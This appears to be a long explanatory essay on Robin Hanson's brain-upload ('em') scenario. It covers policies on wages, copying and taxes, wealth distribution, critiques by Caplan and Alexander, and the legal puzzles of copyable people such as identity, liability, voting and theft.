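| Limit of 4 million lawyers | $50,000 | 4 million | Whoever holds the licences |
| Minimum wage of $50,000 | $50,000 | 4 million | Uploads with jobs |
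| Tax of $10,000 on each upload | $20,000 | 25 million | The government |
| Public ownership of capital | $10,000 | 100 million | There is no difference, but the public gets the income from capital |

**A ban** on uploads would protect lawyers at their clients' expense. Without one, the original lawyers would lose $90,000 each, or $90 billion a year in total. Clients would gain at least that much, because they could hire the same million lawyers for $90 billion less. In this example they would gain about $900 billion, because they would also buy a lot of advice that used to be too expensive. A ban would have to cover imported work too, because clients could otherwise order their contracts from a country that allowed uploads.

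**A limit on copying** lets some uploads compete. With three million uploads and a million human lawyers, each upload earns $40,000 a year more than it costs. If the government auctioned the licences, it could collect up to $120 billion a year, more than twice what the human lawyers lost. If it gave the licences away, the copy families that received them would keep the money. Either way, clients would pay higher fees, and some would take their business to countries without a limit.

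A limit on copying would keep wages up only if it applied to the total number of uploads. If the law instead allowed each person a thousand copies, 100,000 willing lawyers could still supply 100 million copies. Hanson therefore says that keeping upload wages far above costs means preventing most uploads from existing. He counts this against such policies because he thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living. Hughes answers that only people who already exist have rights, and that controls on copying would make perfect sense.

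**A minimum wage** of $50,000 leads to the same number of lawyers, but the uploads with jobs keep the extra money. Hanson objects that uploads would cheat. He imagines an upload called John who needs 10,000 workers, when an upload costs $1 a year to run and the minimum wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost John $1 million a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. His copies are unlikely to report him.

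To enforce a minimum wage for uploads, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run uploads efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product requires. They would also have to stop employers from moving to "free wage zones" in other countries. Hanson concludes that a minimum wage would need global governance, and Hughes agrees.

Hanson doubts that any law could raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. This objection is stronger the cheaper uploads are. If an upload cost $1 a year, human workers still could not compete after a tenfold increase. But in the lawyer example, a tenfold increase would raise the wage from $10,000 to $100,000, which is what lawyers earned originally.

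Uploads would also be hard to hide at first. With today's chips, 10,000 uploads would need about 200 million H100s, five times the forecast world total for the end of 2026. But if better chips eventually brought the cost of an upload down to the average American wage, each upload would need only about 14 of those chips and would be much easier to hide.

Hughes thinks regulation can be worthwhile even if some people cheat. Employers evade minimum wage laws and drivers break speed limits, but he doesn't think governments should give up on either law. He expects automatic monitoring to make enforcement cheaper, though he accepts that it would threaten liberty and privacy. He also suggests requiring uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. This would raise the cost of each hour they work by about 43%, and so raise the wage that people could earn in competition with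 them.

**A tax on copies** of $10,000 a year would double the cost of employing an upload. If the human lawyers all kept working, 24 million uploads would pay $240 billion in tax. That is $240,000 for each human lawyer, three times the pay each had lost. But if clients had much less use for extra lawyers, as in the example with the steeper demand curve, there would be only 1.2 million uploads. The tax would then raise about $12,400 for each human lawyer, who would still have lost $80,000.

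Hanson wrote in 1994 that if politicians had to act, they should tax uploads and copies instead of forbidding them. He noted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. In his example, uploads hand over half their pay and live on $10,000 a year so that each former colleague can receive $240,000.

However, competition would leave those uploads with $10,000 even without the tax. The wage must therefore rise to cover the tax, so the clients pay the tax. The tax also prevents 75 million other uploads from existing.

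If one country did not tax copies, contracts for upload work there could sell for half the price, and uploads could move there over ordinary communication lines. Other governments might respond by taxing their own residents' purchases of upload work, wherever the upload was running.

**Public ownership of capital** gives people another income but doesn't raise wages. Hughes would welcome giving everyone in rich and poor countries shares in mutual funds, and he supports a basic income, a regular payment to everybody. The shares' present owners pay for the policy if a government confiscates them, and taxpayers pay if it buys them.

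A public fund that owns shares would be the hardest policy for a single uncooperative country to undermine, because the fund can own shares in foreign companies. But it would have to buy them before investors expected uploads to make them valuable, and poor countries would have little money to do so.

### Would delay make things better or worse?

Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop uploads anyway. Even with a world government, people might upload and copy themselves in secret.

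He also thought a ban would do harm even if everyone obeyed it, because computers would keep getting cheaper and uploads would arrive more suddenly when it ended. If someone made an upload now and computing prices halved every two years, workers would have about 21 years before the hourly cost of running it fell to the average American wage. After a 30-year ban, the first legal uploads would cost about $1.70 an hour to run.

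Cheap hardware would also give the first uploads a larger advantage. They could run fast from the start and gain years of experience before their rivals began. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job, leaving out many people who were just as well qualified. He therefore expected delay to increase inequality.

These are good arguments against a temporary ban, but they are weaker against a limit on copying that rises a little every year, because employers and governments could learn from a small number of uploads before there were many. Such a limit would still need international agreement and inspections.

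Hughes worries more about change coming too quickly. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson had described an economy that might double every couple of weeks. At that rate it would grow about 67 million-fold in a year, and a legislature might need longer than that to pass its first law on uploads. Hughes calls such rapid change "dangerous and anti-democratic" and would want governments to slow it down. He also thinks most people would try to ban uploading if they expected Hanson's future, so its supporters should first offer them some security.

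Hughes recommends an essay by Nick Bostrom, who thought bans would require everyone to give up too much. Bostrom preferred a "singleton", a single worldwide authority or moral code strong enough to restrain competition. Hughes admits that most people wouldn't want to live under a despot or a super-AI. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, suggests that a tax on rapid copying might encourage uploads to invest more in each copy, although he thinks it is too early to recommend any policy.

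In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review*, Scott Alexander gives a different reason to resist. Hanson asks readers to judge the upload world from the viewpoint of its residents, who might be happy to work nearly all the time. Alexander accepts that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but he still wants to defend them. On this view, people today aren't obliged to let a later population replace them just because that population would be content.

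Hanson's own solution also needs time, because it relies on new financial institutions that would let people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If uploads arrived before these institutions existed, many workers would lose their wages and have nothing to replace them. A delay could be very useful if governments used it to spread ownership, but if they merely waited, Hanson's objections would apply in full.

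### Could almost everyone gain?

Hanson counts a person's ability to earn wages as part of their wealth, along with their house and shares. Uploads would make that ability less valuable, but he expects total wealth to rise, so in principle the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The lawyers' clients could do this easily, since they gain $900 billion while the lawyers lose $90 billion. Compensation would be harder if uploads entered every profession at once, because many of the clients would be losing their own wages.

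Nobody would need compensation if everyone already held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads. If uploads spent much of their pay on repaying those loans, the money would go to the shareholders, who could stop working and still get richer. This would require competition among uploads and laws that let investors enforce their loans.

Hanson therefore claimed that almost everyone *could* gain. He warned that people might fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

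Suppose someone earns $100,000 in wages and $20,000 from investments. If uploads push the wage down to $10,000, the investments must bring in $110,000, or 5.5 times as much as before, to keep total income at $120,000. A colleague with the same job and no investments loses 90% of their income.

At a 5% return, $400,000 of investments produces $20,000 a year. The same investments would produce $110,000 if the return rose to 27.5%. Or investment income might grow in step with the economy. If the economy doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, the income would reach $110,000 in 3.7 years. If it doubled every five years, as the same model implies when computing gets cheaper more slowly, that would take about 12 years. In the meantime, the owner might have to sell investments to pay the bills, which would make the wait longer.

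### Who owns the assets now?

Someone with $400,000 is already in the richer half of American households. According to Kiowa County Press' *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, the poorer half has 67.7 million households, each worth less than $264,000. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* puts their combined wealth at $4.28 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $63,000 per household. That was 2.3% of all household wealth. Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* that the top 1% held 32.5%, the highest share since records began in 1989.

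Suppose a household in the poorer half earns $50,000 and owns $63,000 of assets that return 5%, or $3,150 a year. If its wages fall by 90%, its income from assets must rise about 15-fold to make up the loss.

Even this is too optimistic, because most of these households' wealth isn't in company shares. wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich* puts the poorer half's shares and funds at about $370 billion, or roughly $5,500 per household. The richest 0.1% have $16.15 trillion. Beren notes that a housing crash once nearly wiped out the poorer half's net worth, which shows how much of it depends on homes. Hanson warned in 1994 that tax laws encouraged people to keep too much of their wealth in real estate. A house might gain value in an upload economy, but its owner would have to borrow, sell or take in a tenant to live on the gain.

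People who own few shares may gain little when total wealth rises, as the recent stock market boom shows. American household wealth grew by about $26 trillion between the end of Joe Biden's presidency and mid-2026. Less than $0.5 trillion of that went to the poorer half of households, according to Fakti.bg's *Wealth boom meets price shock in US*, which cites Reuters. All these figures are estimates, because the detailed survey behind them takes place only every three years and statisticians project the results forward, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

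A public fund could offset much of the fall in wages if returns rose enough. If it owned a tenth of American household wealth, it would have about $18.6 trillion. At a 5% return, it could pay each household about $6,900 a year. At 27.5%, it could pay about $38,000, which would replace most of the $45,000 in wages that the household in the example lost.

Hughes asks Hanson to also consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day. Uploads that cost $10,000 a year wouldn't compete with someone who earns $1,000. The poorest workers might therefore be the last to lose their wages, but they would have the least to fall back on.

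### Who would count as poor?

Hughes wants to redistribute from rich to poor, whether they are people or uploads. Hanson replies that it isn't obvious who the poor would be. A copy family with a million members who each earn $10,000 a year has an income of $10 billion. The family is extremely rich if it counts as one person, but if each copy counts separately, each member is poorer than a retired lawyer who lives on $240,000 of tax revenue.

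People also need more money to survive than uploads do, so a person may be closer to starvation than an upload with a lower income. If uploads that don't yet exist also count, the worst off are those that a tax or limit prevents from ever existing.

Hanson leans towards treating copies separately, because they would soon become different from each other. He would give some weight to biological humans' higher living costs, but much less if they could become uploads and refused. Hughes partly agrees but thinks it would be politically disastrous to describe everyone who stays biological as undeserving.

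This dispute largely disappears if uploads aren't conscious, although a tax that made them poorer might still affect their work or make them rebel.

### Would people's property be safe?

Dividends can replace wages only if people keep their property once uploads greatly outnumber them. Hanson argues that the best way to protect that property is to integrate uploads into society. For example, short people could in theory kill all the tall people and take their possessions, but they don't, partly because they have tall friends and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be attacked next. Violence is more common between groups that live separate lives, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners.

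Hanson therefore wants uploads to live and work among people, and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He advises against banishing them to space or the seas, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. This last advice is hard to reconcile with taxing copies to compensate workers, because a tax that took half of every upload's pay would surely count as heavy.

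In *Robin's Turing Test* (Bet On It), Caplan doubts that people would accept uploads as equals. He expects people to treat uploads worse than they treat non-human mammals, and more like video game characters. If he is right, the friendships that Hanson relies on may never form.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares people to pensioners. Workers don't kill pensioners and take their savings, because this would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone depends on. Uploads might leave people alone for the same reason, especially since retired uploads would also be slow and live on savings.

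Caplan's 2016 Econlib review objects that uploads would have too many chances to change their minds. In Hanson's book, they live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of uploads has just a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a human year contains 100 generations, the chance of a seizure within that year is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

In *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doesn't dispute the calculation. He answers that he offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he can say little about what happens after the first year or two. In a 2016 rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan asked what was wrong with his argument if people were not likely to be wiped out. Caplan himself doesn't expect people to be wiped out, because he thinks employers would copy only very docile people.

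Caplan made up the 0.5% figure, and the result depends heavily on how fast uploads run. On hardware like today's, they might think about five times as fast as people, so a 25-year generation of uploads would last five human years. The same assumption would then give a risk of about 0.1% a year, and people would have much longer to notice that relations were getting worse and respond.

People could also lose their place in the economy without any revolt. Alexander imagines companies replacing their workers, then their managers and finally their human shareholders with software, because at each step the companies that remove people are more efficient than those that keep them. Eventually, companies trade only with one another and no person benefits.

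Hanson expected a milder version of this. He wrote that people who didn't want many copies should get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Caplan objects to the word "marginalized", arguing that nobody pities General Motors' main shareholders for not building the cars themselves. But owners who spend part of their returns will fall behind those who reinvest everything. If the economy grows at a continuous rate of 45% a year and a family's wealth grows at 35%, the family's share of the economy halves in about seven years, even as its wealth grows elevenfold.

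## What kind of society does Hanson predict?

Hanson predicts a society of trillions of uploads, most of them copies of about a thousand people. They think roughly a thousand times as fast as humans, live in a few very dense cities and work most of the time, often as copies that last only an hour or so. Biological humans live outside these cities and support themselves with income from investments. He expects this era to last a year or two of ordinary time and says little about what comes next.

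Hanson has good arguments for his predictions about copying, assuming uploads are cheap. His predictions about speed and cities are weaker because they depend on very fast hardware and very fast economic growth, and his predictions about character, religion and politics are weaker still.

### One changed technology

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that uploads are cheap and works out what would follow, so the book is best described as a conditional forecast. According to the Slate Star Codex review, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall. If the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, those figures imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold.

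Hanson's central assumption is that uploads are opaque. In a talk on the book, he says an operator can start an upload, stop it, copy it, erase it or change its speed, but can't combine one person's musical skill with another's memory of Christmas. He allows a limited set of "tweaks", which Alexander compares to psychiatric drugs. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and that other AI is less than halfway to human level when uploads arrive.

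Hanson then goes through one subject at a time, from physics to sociology, and applies a standard result to a world with uploads. When a question gets too hard, he moves on to the next. He describes what would happen if people did little to prevent it. He skips the transition because people behave more predictably once they are used to a new way of life.

Hanson cites the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 described life a century later, to show that such forecasting can work. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient, and Alexander sees the same reasoning in Hanson's assumption that competition will lead people to the best institutions. This complaint is fair about the book's politics, because Hanson expects uploads to make decisions using prediction markets, in which people bet on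 outcomes, and he has promoted these markets for decades.

### Speed and distance

Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. Employers could therefore choose a speed for each job. An upload that drives a slow truck or talks to humans would run slowly, while managers and programmers would run fast.

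Fast uploads would have trouble talking to anyone far away. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a human experiences a 100-millisecond signal delay as 100 seconds. People don't notice delays shorter than their reaction time, which is about a tenth of a second. A signal has to travel there and back at no more than the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest distance for a natural conversation is

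*d* = (300,000 km/s × 0.1 s) / (2 × speed) = 15,000 km / speed

where "speed" is the upload's speed as a multiple of a human's.

| Speed | A 100-millisecond delay feels like | Greatest distance for natural conversation | One month feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 1 month |
| 16 times | 1.6 seconds | 940 km | 16 months |
| 1,000 times | 100 seconds | 15 km | 83 years |
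| 1 million times | 28 hours | 15 metres | 83,000 years |

The last column matters because Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month and that jobs change with it. A slow upload's training would soon be out of date, but an upload running at 1,000 times human speed could have a whole career before the economy doubled. Running even faster would leave fewer colleagues within reach, so Hanson's best guess for the typical speed is 1,000 times.

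This guess depends on the economy doubling every month, which Caplan calls the book's "single craziest claim". If the economy doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's earlier growth model, an upload would get the same 83 years at about 55 times human speed and could live 270 kilometres from its colleagues. On hardware like today's, which might run uploads at five times human speed, colleagues could be 3,000 kilometres apart and would have little reason to crowd together.

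### Dense, hot cities

If uploads run a thousand times faster than people, those who work together have to live near each other. Traffic congestion limits the size of human cities, but uploads can meet in a virtual room without moving their hardware. Hanson therefore expects most of them to live in a few enormous cities.

Because densely packed computers produce a great deal of heat, Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half of a city's volume. The pipes would bring in icy slurry and carry out nearly boiling water. He expects most of the faster uploads to be near the centre, along with work that requires many people to interact.

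To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour flight would feel like six weeks. Uploads would make most goods locally and have very little interest in space travel. Those doing physical work would need bodies that could move as quickly as they thought. Small limbs can change direction faster than large ones, so Hanson gives an upload running at this speed a body about a millimetre tall.

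In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan objects that working from home hasn't produced much larger cities, and asks why virtual beings would need to live near one another. Signal delay explains why members of a team would live within 15 kilometres of one another, but not why thousands of unrelated teams would want to share a city.

### A thousand people, copied many times

Hanson expects employers to copy mostly the best workers, so most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive copy families, each known by a single name such as "John". Members would trust one another more than relatives do today, so a family could borrow, negotiate and take part in politics as a unit.

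Firms could spread the cost of training over many copies, so they could afford to train a few candidates and copy only the best. Most working uploads would have a mental age of 50 or more, when productivity peaks, and children would be rare.

To predict what uploads would be like, Hanson looks at how highly productive people differ from others today. He concludes that uploads would tend to be clever, conscientious, married and religious. Even a weak link between a trait and productivity could matter because the selection is so extreme. Suppose religiousness and productivity both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.1. The thousand most productive of seven billion people would be more than five standard deviations above average in productivity. On average, they would be about half a standard deviation more religious than the general population, and about 70% of them would be more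 religious than the average person.

But religious people might be more productive today because their congregations support them. An upload that could turn to a million copies of itself might not need a congregation.

Hanson also expects poverty to make uploads more traditional, since subsistence farmers valued order, religion and hard work. In his main Econlib critique, Caplan says there is "near-zero correlation between income and conservatism" in the usual sense of the word. Hanson replied, as quoted on Econlib, that he had explained what he meant by conservatism and cited studies linking nations' culture to their wealth. Those studies don't show what would happen to an adult from a rich country who woke up as a poor upload with all their old values.

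### Copies made for one job

Hanson calls a copy that does one short task and then ends or retires a "spur". He expects spurs to do most of the work, since employers wouldn't have to pay for hardware while the spurs rested. Many of their tasks would last about an hour, because people's mental performance falls by about 0.1% for every minute they work without a break.

In his talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Every morning, a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. He remembers a life of leisure, although he and his copies spent about 99% of their hours working.

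Whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends, so spurs suit a plumbing repair better than a long legal dispute. Uploads would also have to accept ending. Hanson compares a spur to someone at a party who has taken a drug and won't remember the evening. That person could think "I'm about to die" or "I won't remember this tomorrow". Hanson expects uploads to take the second view, because those who did would get more work.

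### Leisure, retirement and biological humans

Hanson expects uploads to spend their leisure in virtual reality, where a beautiful house costs very little compared with running the brain of its occupant. A convincing virtual butler would usually be too expensive, because the butler would need a mind too. Hanson thinks uploads might work 12 hours of each day they experience, which would limit their leisure time.

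Hanson thinks minds become less flexible with experience, so uploads would have to retire after perhaps a century of work. They could afford to retire by running more slowly. In an example from Slate Star Codex, running at human speed costs $100 a year and an upload has saved $10. At 1% interest, the savings earn ten cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of human speed. The upload would experience about one week every 19 years, and its survival would depend on nobody destroying the data centre.

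Biological humans, whom Hanson compares to pensioners, would live on their savings far from the uploads' cities. They couldn't take much part in the uploads' affairs, because an hour-long meeting at human speed would last six weeks for a typical upload.

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan complains that only about 2% of the book is about humans, even though Hanson claims to take no position on whether uploads are conscious. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans during the era. Caplan called this "bizarre", because in Hanson's scenario they all become rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would happen to their politics. Caplan seems right that the book's limited treatment of humans is a large gap.

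### Would employers choose the most docile people?

In his most damaging objection, Caplan accepts that employers would copy only a few people, but asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. If they did, he thinks there would be little point in discussing uploads' love lives or religion, and that uploads would hardly differ from other AI.

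Caplan expects uploads to be slaves. Hanson quotes his reasons in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias: most people wouldn't see uploads as human, so most legal systems wouldn't either, and the humans who created the uploads would decide whose brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in. Caplan thinks owners would use pain and fear. Employers rarely do this now because their workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly. Owners would also know how much each copy could produce, so they wouldn't waste punishment on impossible quotas.

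Hanson answers that most people in history weren't slaves, and that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. He thinks an upload should be compared with the few hundred most productive people alive, who aren't motivated by torture. The first scans would also destroy the brain, so the first uploads would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless somebody killed people for their scans.

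He adds that owning a worker who would otherwise earn a subsistence wage brings little profit. This seems to conflict with Hanson's summary of the book, which puts most wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and supporting utilities. If a free upload earned four times its costs, an owner who paid only those costs would keep three quarters of the wage.

Hanson also published a summary of research on slavery to support his case, but Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that some of its statements were wrong and others debatable. The argument about volunteers is stronger, but it doesn't apply to an upload whose file is stolen, and Hanson says most uploads would fear such theft.

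At Hanson's request, Caplan checked five random pages of the book. He agreed that firms could copy their best teams and quickly displace weaker rivals, but he rejected the idea of copy families because he thinks uploads would belong to their owners' teams. Caplan judged the pages 80% wrong. Hanson used the same comments to put the figure at 63%, and said half of those objections assumed that uploads would be literally robot-like.

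Neither number measures accuracy, because there is no upload society to compare with the book. By Hanson's count, though, nearly a third of the predictions on those pages depend on uploads having ordinary human motives. Caplan's claim that uploads would never disagree with one another goes too far, because they would be copies of real people, and all real people sometimes disagree. It is much more plausible that employers would choose the more obedient people among those who were good at the job.

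### Which predictions need only cheap copying?

In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson listed predictions that he thought would hold whatever personalities uploads had. They include low wages, cheap training, short-lived copies and limits on conversation from signal delay. Some of these depend on other assumptions, so the table separates them further.

| Prediction | Is cheap copying enough? | What else must be true |
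|---|---|---|
| Firms train a few workers and copy the best | Yes | Nothing more |
| A few people supply most workers | Nearly | Employers and copy families compete |
| Short-lived copies do most of the work | Nearly | Uploads accept ending, or have no choice |
| Uploads typically run at 1,000 times human speed | No | Very fast hardware, and an economy that doubles monthly |
| Most uploads live in a few huge cities | No | High speeds, and large gains from having many neighbours |
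| Copy families act as financial and political units | No | Uploads have legal rights, and copies stay loyal |
| Uploads are mostly married and religious | No | Today's correlations continue, and nobody edits those traits away |
| Humans live comfortably on investments | No | Most people own enough, and their property stays safe |

The first three rows would still hold if ems were slaves, as Caplan argues they would be, because an owner has as much reason as an employer to train one worker and copy the result.

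### How long would uploads stay human?

Alexander accepts much of Hanson's economics but doubts that uploads would keep human minds for long. Hanson suggests that uploads might use tweaks to suppress sexual desire. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already do that, and expects such suppression "about ten minutes" into the era of uploads. He thinks employers would also give uploads the equivalent of stimulants, aimed only at the useful parts of the brain, so their minds couldn't wander at work.

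His worst case is an employer who controls an upload's reward centres, the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and motivation. Such an upload might never want to think about anything but its current task. Researchers could develop these changes quickly by testing them on thousands of identical copies and restoring a saved version whenever something went wrong.

In *Alexander on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the behaviour Alexander expects employers to remove is often productive. Workers do better with breaks however motivated they are, people whose minds wander notice hidden problems, and those who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. His example was Alexander, a psychiatrist who also writes long essays and would probably not get more done if a drug made him forget about sex.

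This is a good argument against crude changes but a weaker one against small changes found by experiment. The rewards for finding those would be huge. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that an upload modified to do the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry.

Hanson's defence therefore depends on uploads staying opaque. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor listed this among Hanson's most uncertain assumptions, along with the idea that uploads would experience many centuries before anyone built AI from scratch. Researchers running at a thousand times human speed would do a thousand years of work in one calendar year, using subjects they could copy and restart at will. It would be surprising if they could still make only crude tweaks after that.

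### What if other AI comes first?

Alexander also thought human-level AI would probably arrive before uploads. He complained that Hanson dismissed large surveys of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations, and hadn't asked neuroscientists when uploading might be possible. Hanson cited a study of government spending on crop research to argue that more funding wouldn't speed up AI research much. Alexander added that engineers usually build new machines without copying biology, as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

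Hanson replied that he claimed less expertise on how likely the scenario was than on what would happen in it. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that his estimate of roughly a century for uploads wasn't central to the book. The book's premise was that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, even if they took many centuries. That order now looks unlikely. Hanson still presented the scenario in 2026, in a talk with the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

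In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that uploads could matter even alongside other AI. AI runs on computers that keep getting better, while human minds run on brains that hardly improve. Emulation would remove AI's advantage by letting human minds run on computers too. But the chips needed for one upload could still run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

Some of Hanson's predictions could come true without uploads. AI developers already train a model once, run many copies of it and end a copy when its task is finished. His predictions about marriage, religion and retirement would not apply to AI models, because he based those predictions on human behavior.

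## What legal and moral problems would copyable people raise?

Lawmakers have always been able to assume that one person stays one person. If two uploads of the same woman start running at the same time, both remember buying her house, marrying her husband and committing any crimes she committed. Courts would have to decide who owns the house and who goes to prison. People could settle many property questions by agreement before being copied. Theft of a copy is harder to deal with, because the victim may never find out. People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether a huge population of poor uploads would be a good thing.

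### Which copy is the original?

Suppose technicians scan Ann's brain, destroying it in the process, and start two uploads from the scan. Both have an equally good claim to be Ann. But if each is Ann, they must be the same person, which is plainly false once one is in Paris and the other in Rome. Philosophers call this the branching problem.

One answer is that neither upload is Ann, so she died in the scanner. Another is that she would have survived if the technicians had started only one upload. Her survival would then depend on whether somebody in another building had started a second copy, which seems strange.

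Chalmers gives an argument on each side of whether a person survives uploading. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed and an upload of him starts running next door. Dave is still sitting in his chair, so the upload isn't Dave. Destroying Dave's brain would hardly turn the upload into him, so a destructive scan seems to kill him. Now suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month. If he survives every step, he survives the whole process and ends up as an upload.

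Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest kind of uploading and is fairly confident that people would survive it. This won't reassure the first volunteers, because engineers expect to upload them by slicing up their brains instead.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about identity. In his view, a person's survival consists of physical connections and psychological ones, such as memories and intentions, and there is no further fact about whether the later person is the same one. If Ann's memories and intentions continue in two uploads, there may be no answer to which upload is Ann, but she has lost nothing important by having two successors instead of one.

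*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* points out that people usually want to upload because they want to survive. Parfit argued that survival matters in the way people think only if there is a further fact about identity. But defenders of uploading usually say that identity is just a pattern, with no further fact. If they and Parfit are both right, the view that lets them survive uploading also undermines their reason for wanting it. Someone who accepts this might still want an upload to finish their book or look after their children.

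Opinion is divided on whether a person would survive being copied. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 40% called this death and 35% called it survival. In the paper's own survey, 16 of 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains at least leaned towards thinking that emulation would be genuine revival, but people in that field have unusual reasons to hope so.

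Most volunteers for destructive scanning would presumably be people who believed they would survive it. Their uploads would inherit that belief, so almost all of them would say they had survived. Their agreement would not be evidence that the next volunteer would survive, though it might be very persuasive.

### Houses, contracts and husbands

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property, and whether inactive backups should get a share too. If Ann had $400,000 and became 100 uploads, equal shares would give each $4,000. If backups counted, someone with three backups would own only a quarter of their house.

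In Hanson's example, the original keeps everything and the copy starts from scratch. This works only if there is an original. After a destructive scan, two uploads started from the same file at the same moment have equal claims.

Before the scan, Ann could avoid most of this by signing a document that says what each upload will get. Both uploads would remember signing it, so neither could claim to be surprised. The law would still need default rules for people who signed nothing and for copies made without permission.

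Contracts need similar rules. A firm that hired Ann for 40 hours a week shouldn't get 80 hours for the same salary. If Ann owed a bank $100,000, the bank could pursue either upload but should collect the debt only once.

Marriage is more difficult, because the husband also has a say and both uploads may love him. If one upload keeps the marriage, as Hanson suggests the original would, the other wakes up remembering the marriage but is no longer his wife.

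### Which copies should a court punish?

Suppose a man commits fraud and then makes 999 copies of himself. If only the original is guilty, he can delete himself and leave 999 innocent successors with the same character and possibly the money. If all of them are guilty, a ten-year sentence becomes 10,000 years in prison for one crime. A court could divide a fine among them, but dividing the prison sentence would give each of them 3.65 days, which would be hard to justify.

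If one copy commits the fraud after the copying, the others had no part in it. Hanson nevertheless suggests in a footnote that the law could hold every copy responsible for what any of them does. He calls this workable, "though perhaps not optimal". Courts would impose fines where possible, and the copies could buy insurance so that one member's crime didn't ruin the rest.

Suppose each member of a family of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance each year of incurring a $1 million fine. The family would average one fine a year, so insurance would cost each member about $1,000 plus the insurer's expenses. If an upload otherwise cost $10,000 a year to run, insurance would raise its cost, and therefore the subsistence wage, by about 10%.

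Collective liability would be most useful for copies that exist for only an hour. Such a copy has no savings and no future, so threats of punishment mean little to it, but its family has plenty to lose and would therefore have good reason to supervise it. The rule is much less fair to a copy that has lived separately for 50 years and is held liable for a relative it has never met. Insurance also can't take the place of a prison sentence.

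Copies would also know one another's secrets. Sandberg notes that this would make them obvious witnesses. Many countries don't force defendants to testify against themselves, so courts would have to decide whether this protection also covers testimony from copies who share the defendant's memories.

### One person, one vote

If every copy can vote, anyone who can afford enough copies can buy an election. A candidate could overturn a majority of 10,000 by running 10,000 loyal copies for the hour it takes to vote. At October 2026 chip prices, that would cost about $550 million. If running an upload cost no more than the average American wage, the same hour of voting would cost $380,000.

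Governments could refuse votes to copies, but in a society like the one Hanson predicts, this would exclude nearly everyone. They could instead give each copy family one vote to share. A shared vote seems reasonable just after copying, but much less so once the copies have spent decades in different jobs and cities.

A waiting period before copies could vote might help. If it lasted 18 years, renting 10,000 copies for that long at $38 an hour would cost about $60 billion. But copies with jobs would pay for themselves, so a patient family could still grow into a majority. Hanson thought that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes. He also thought large families would find it easy to choose a representative, but he didn't say how many seats they should get.

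### Stolen people

Stealing a copy of an upload would be harder to notice than kidnapping a person, because the victim would still be at home, unaware of the theft. Hanson warned that thieves with a single copy could make millions more and use torture to force them to work. The torture would leave no marks on their bodies, and the thieves could erase a copy's memory of it by restoring the copy to an earlier state.

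At first, an upload's size would offer some protection against theft. An upload might take up about three petabytes, which would take four weeks to send over a ten-gigabit connection, and the thief would need about 20,000 H100 chips to run it. A government could manage this, but few criminals could. However, a stored file doesn't age, so someone could steal an upload and wait 20 years for hardware to get cheaper.

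Hanson expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about their security. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls designed to self-destruct if anyone broke into them, and avoid travelling as data without strong encryption. But encryption protects an upload mainly while it is stored or in transit. Ordinary computers have to decrypt a program to run it, so an upload has to trust whoever controls the machine it runs on.

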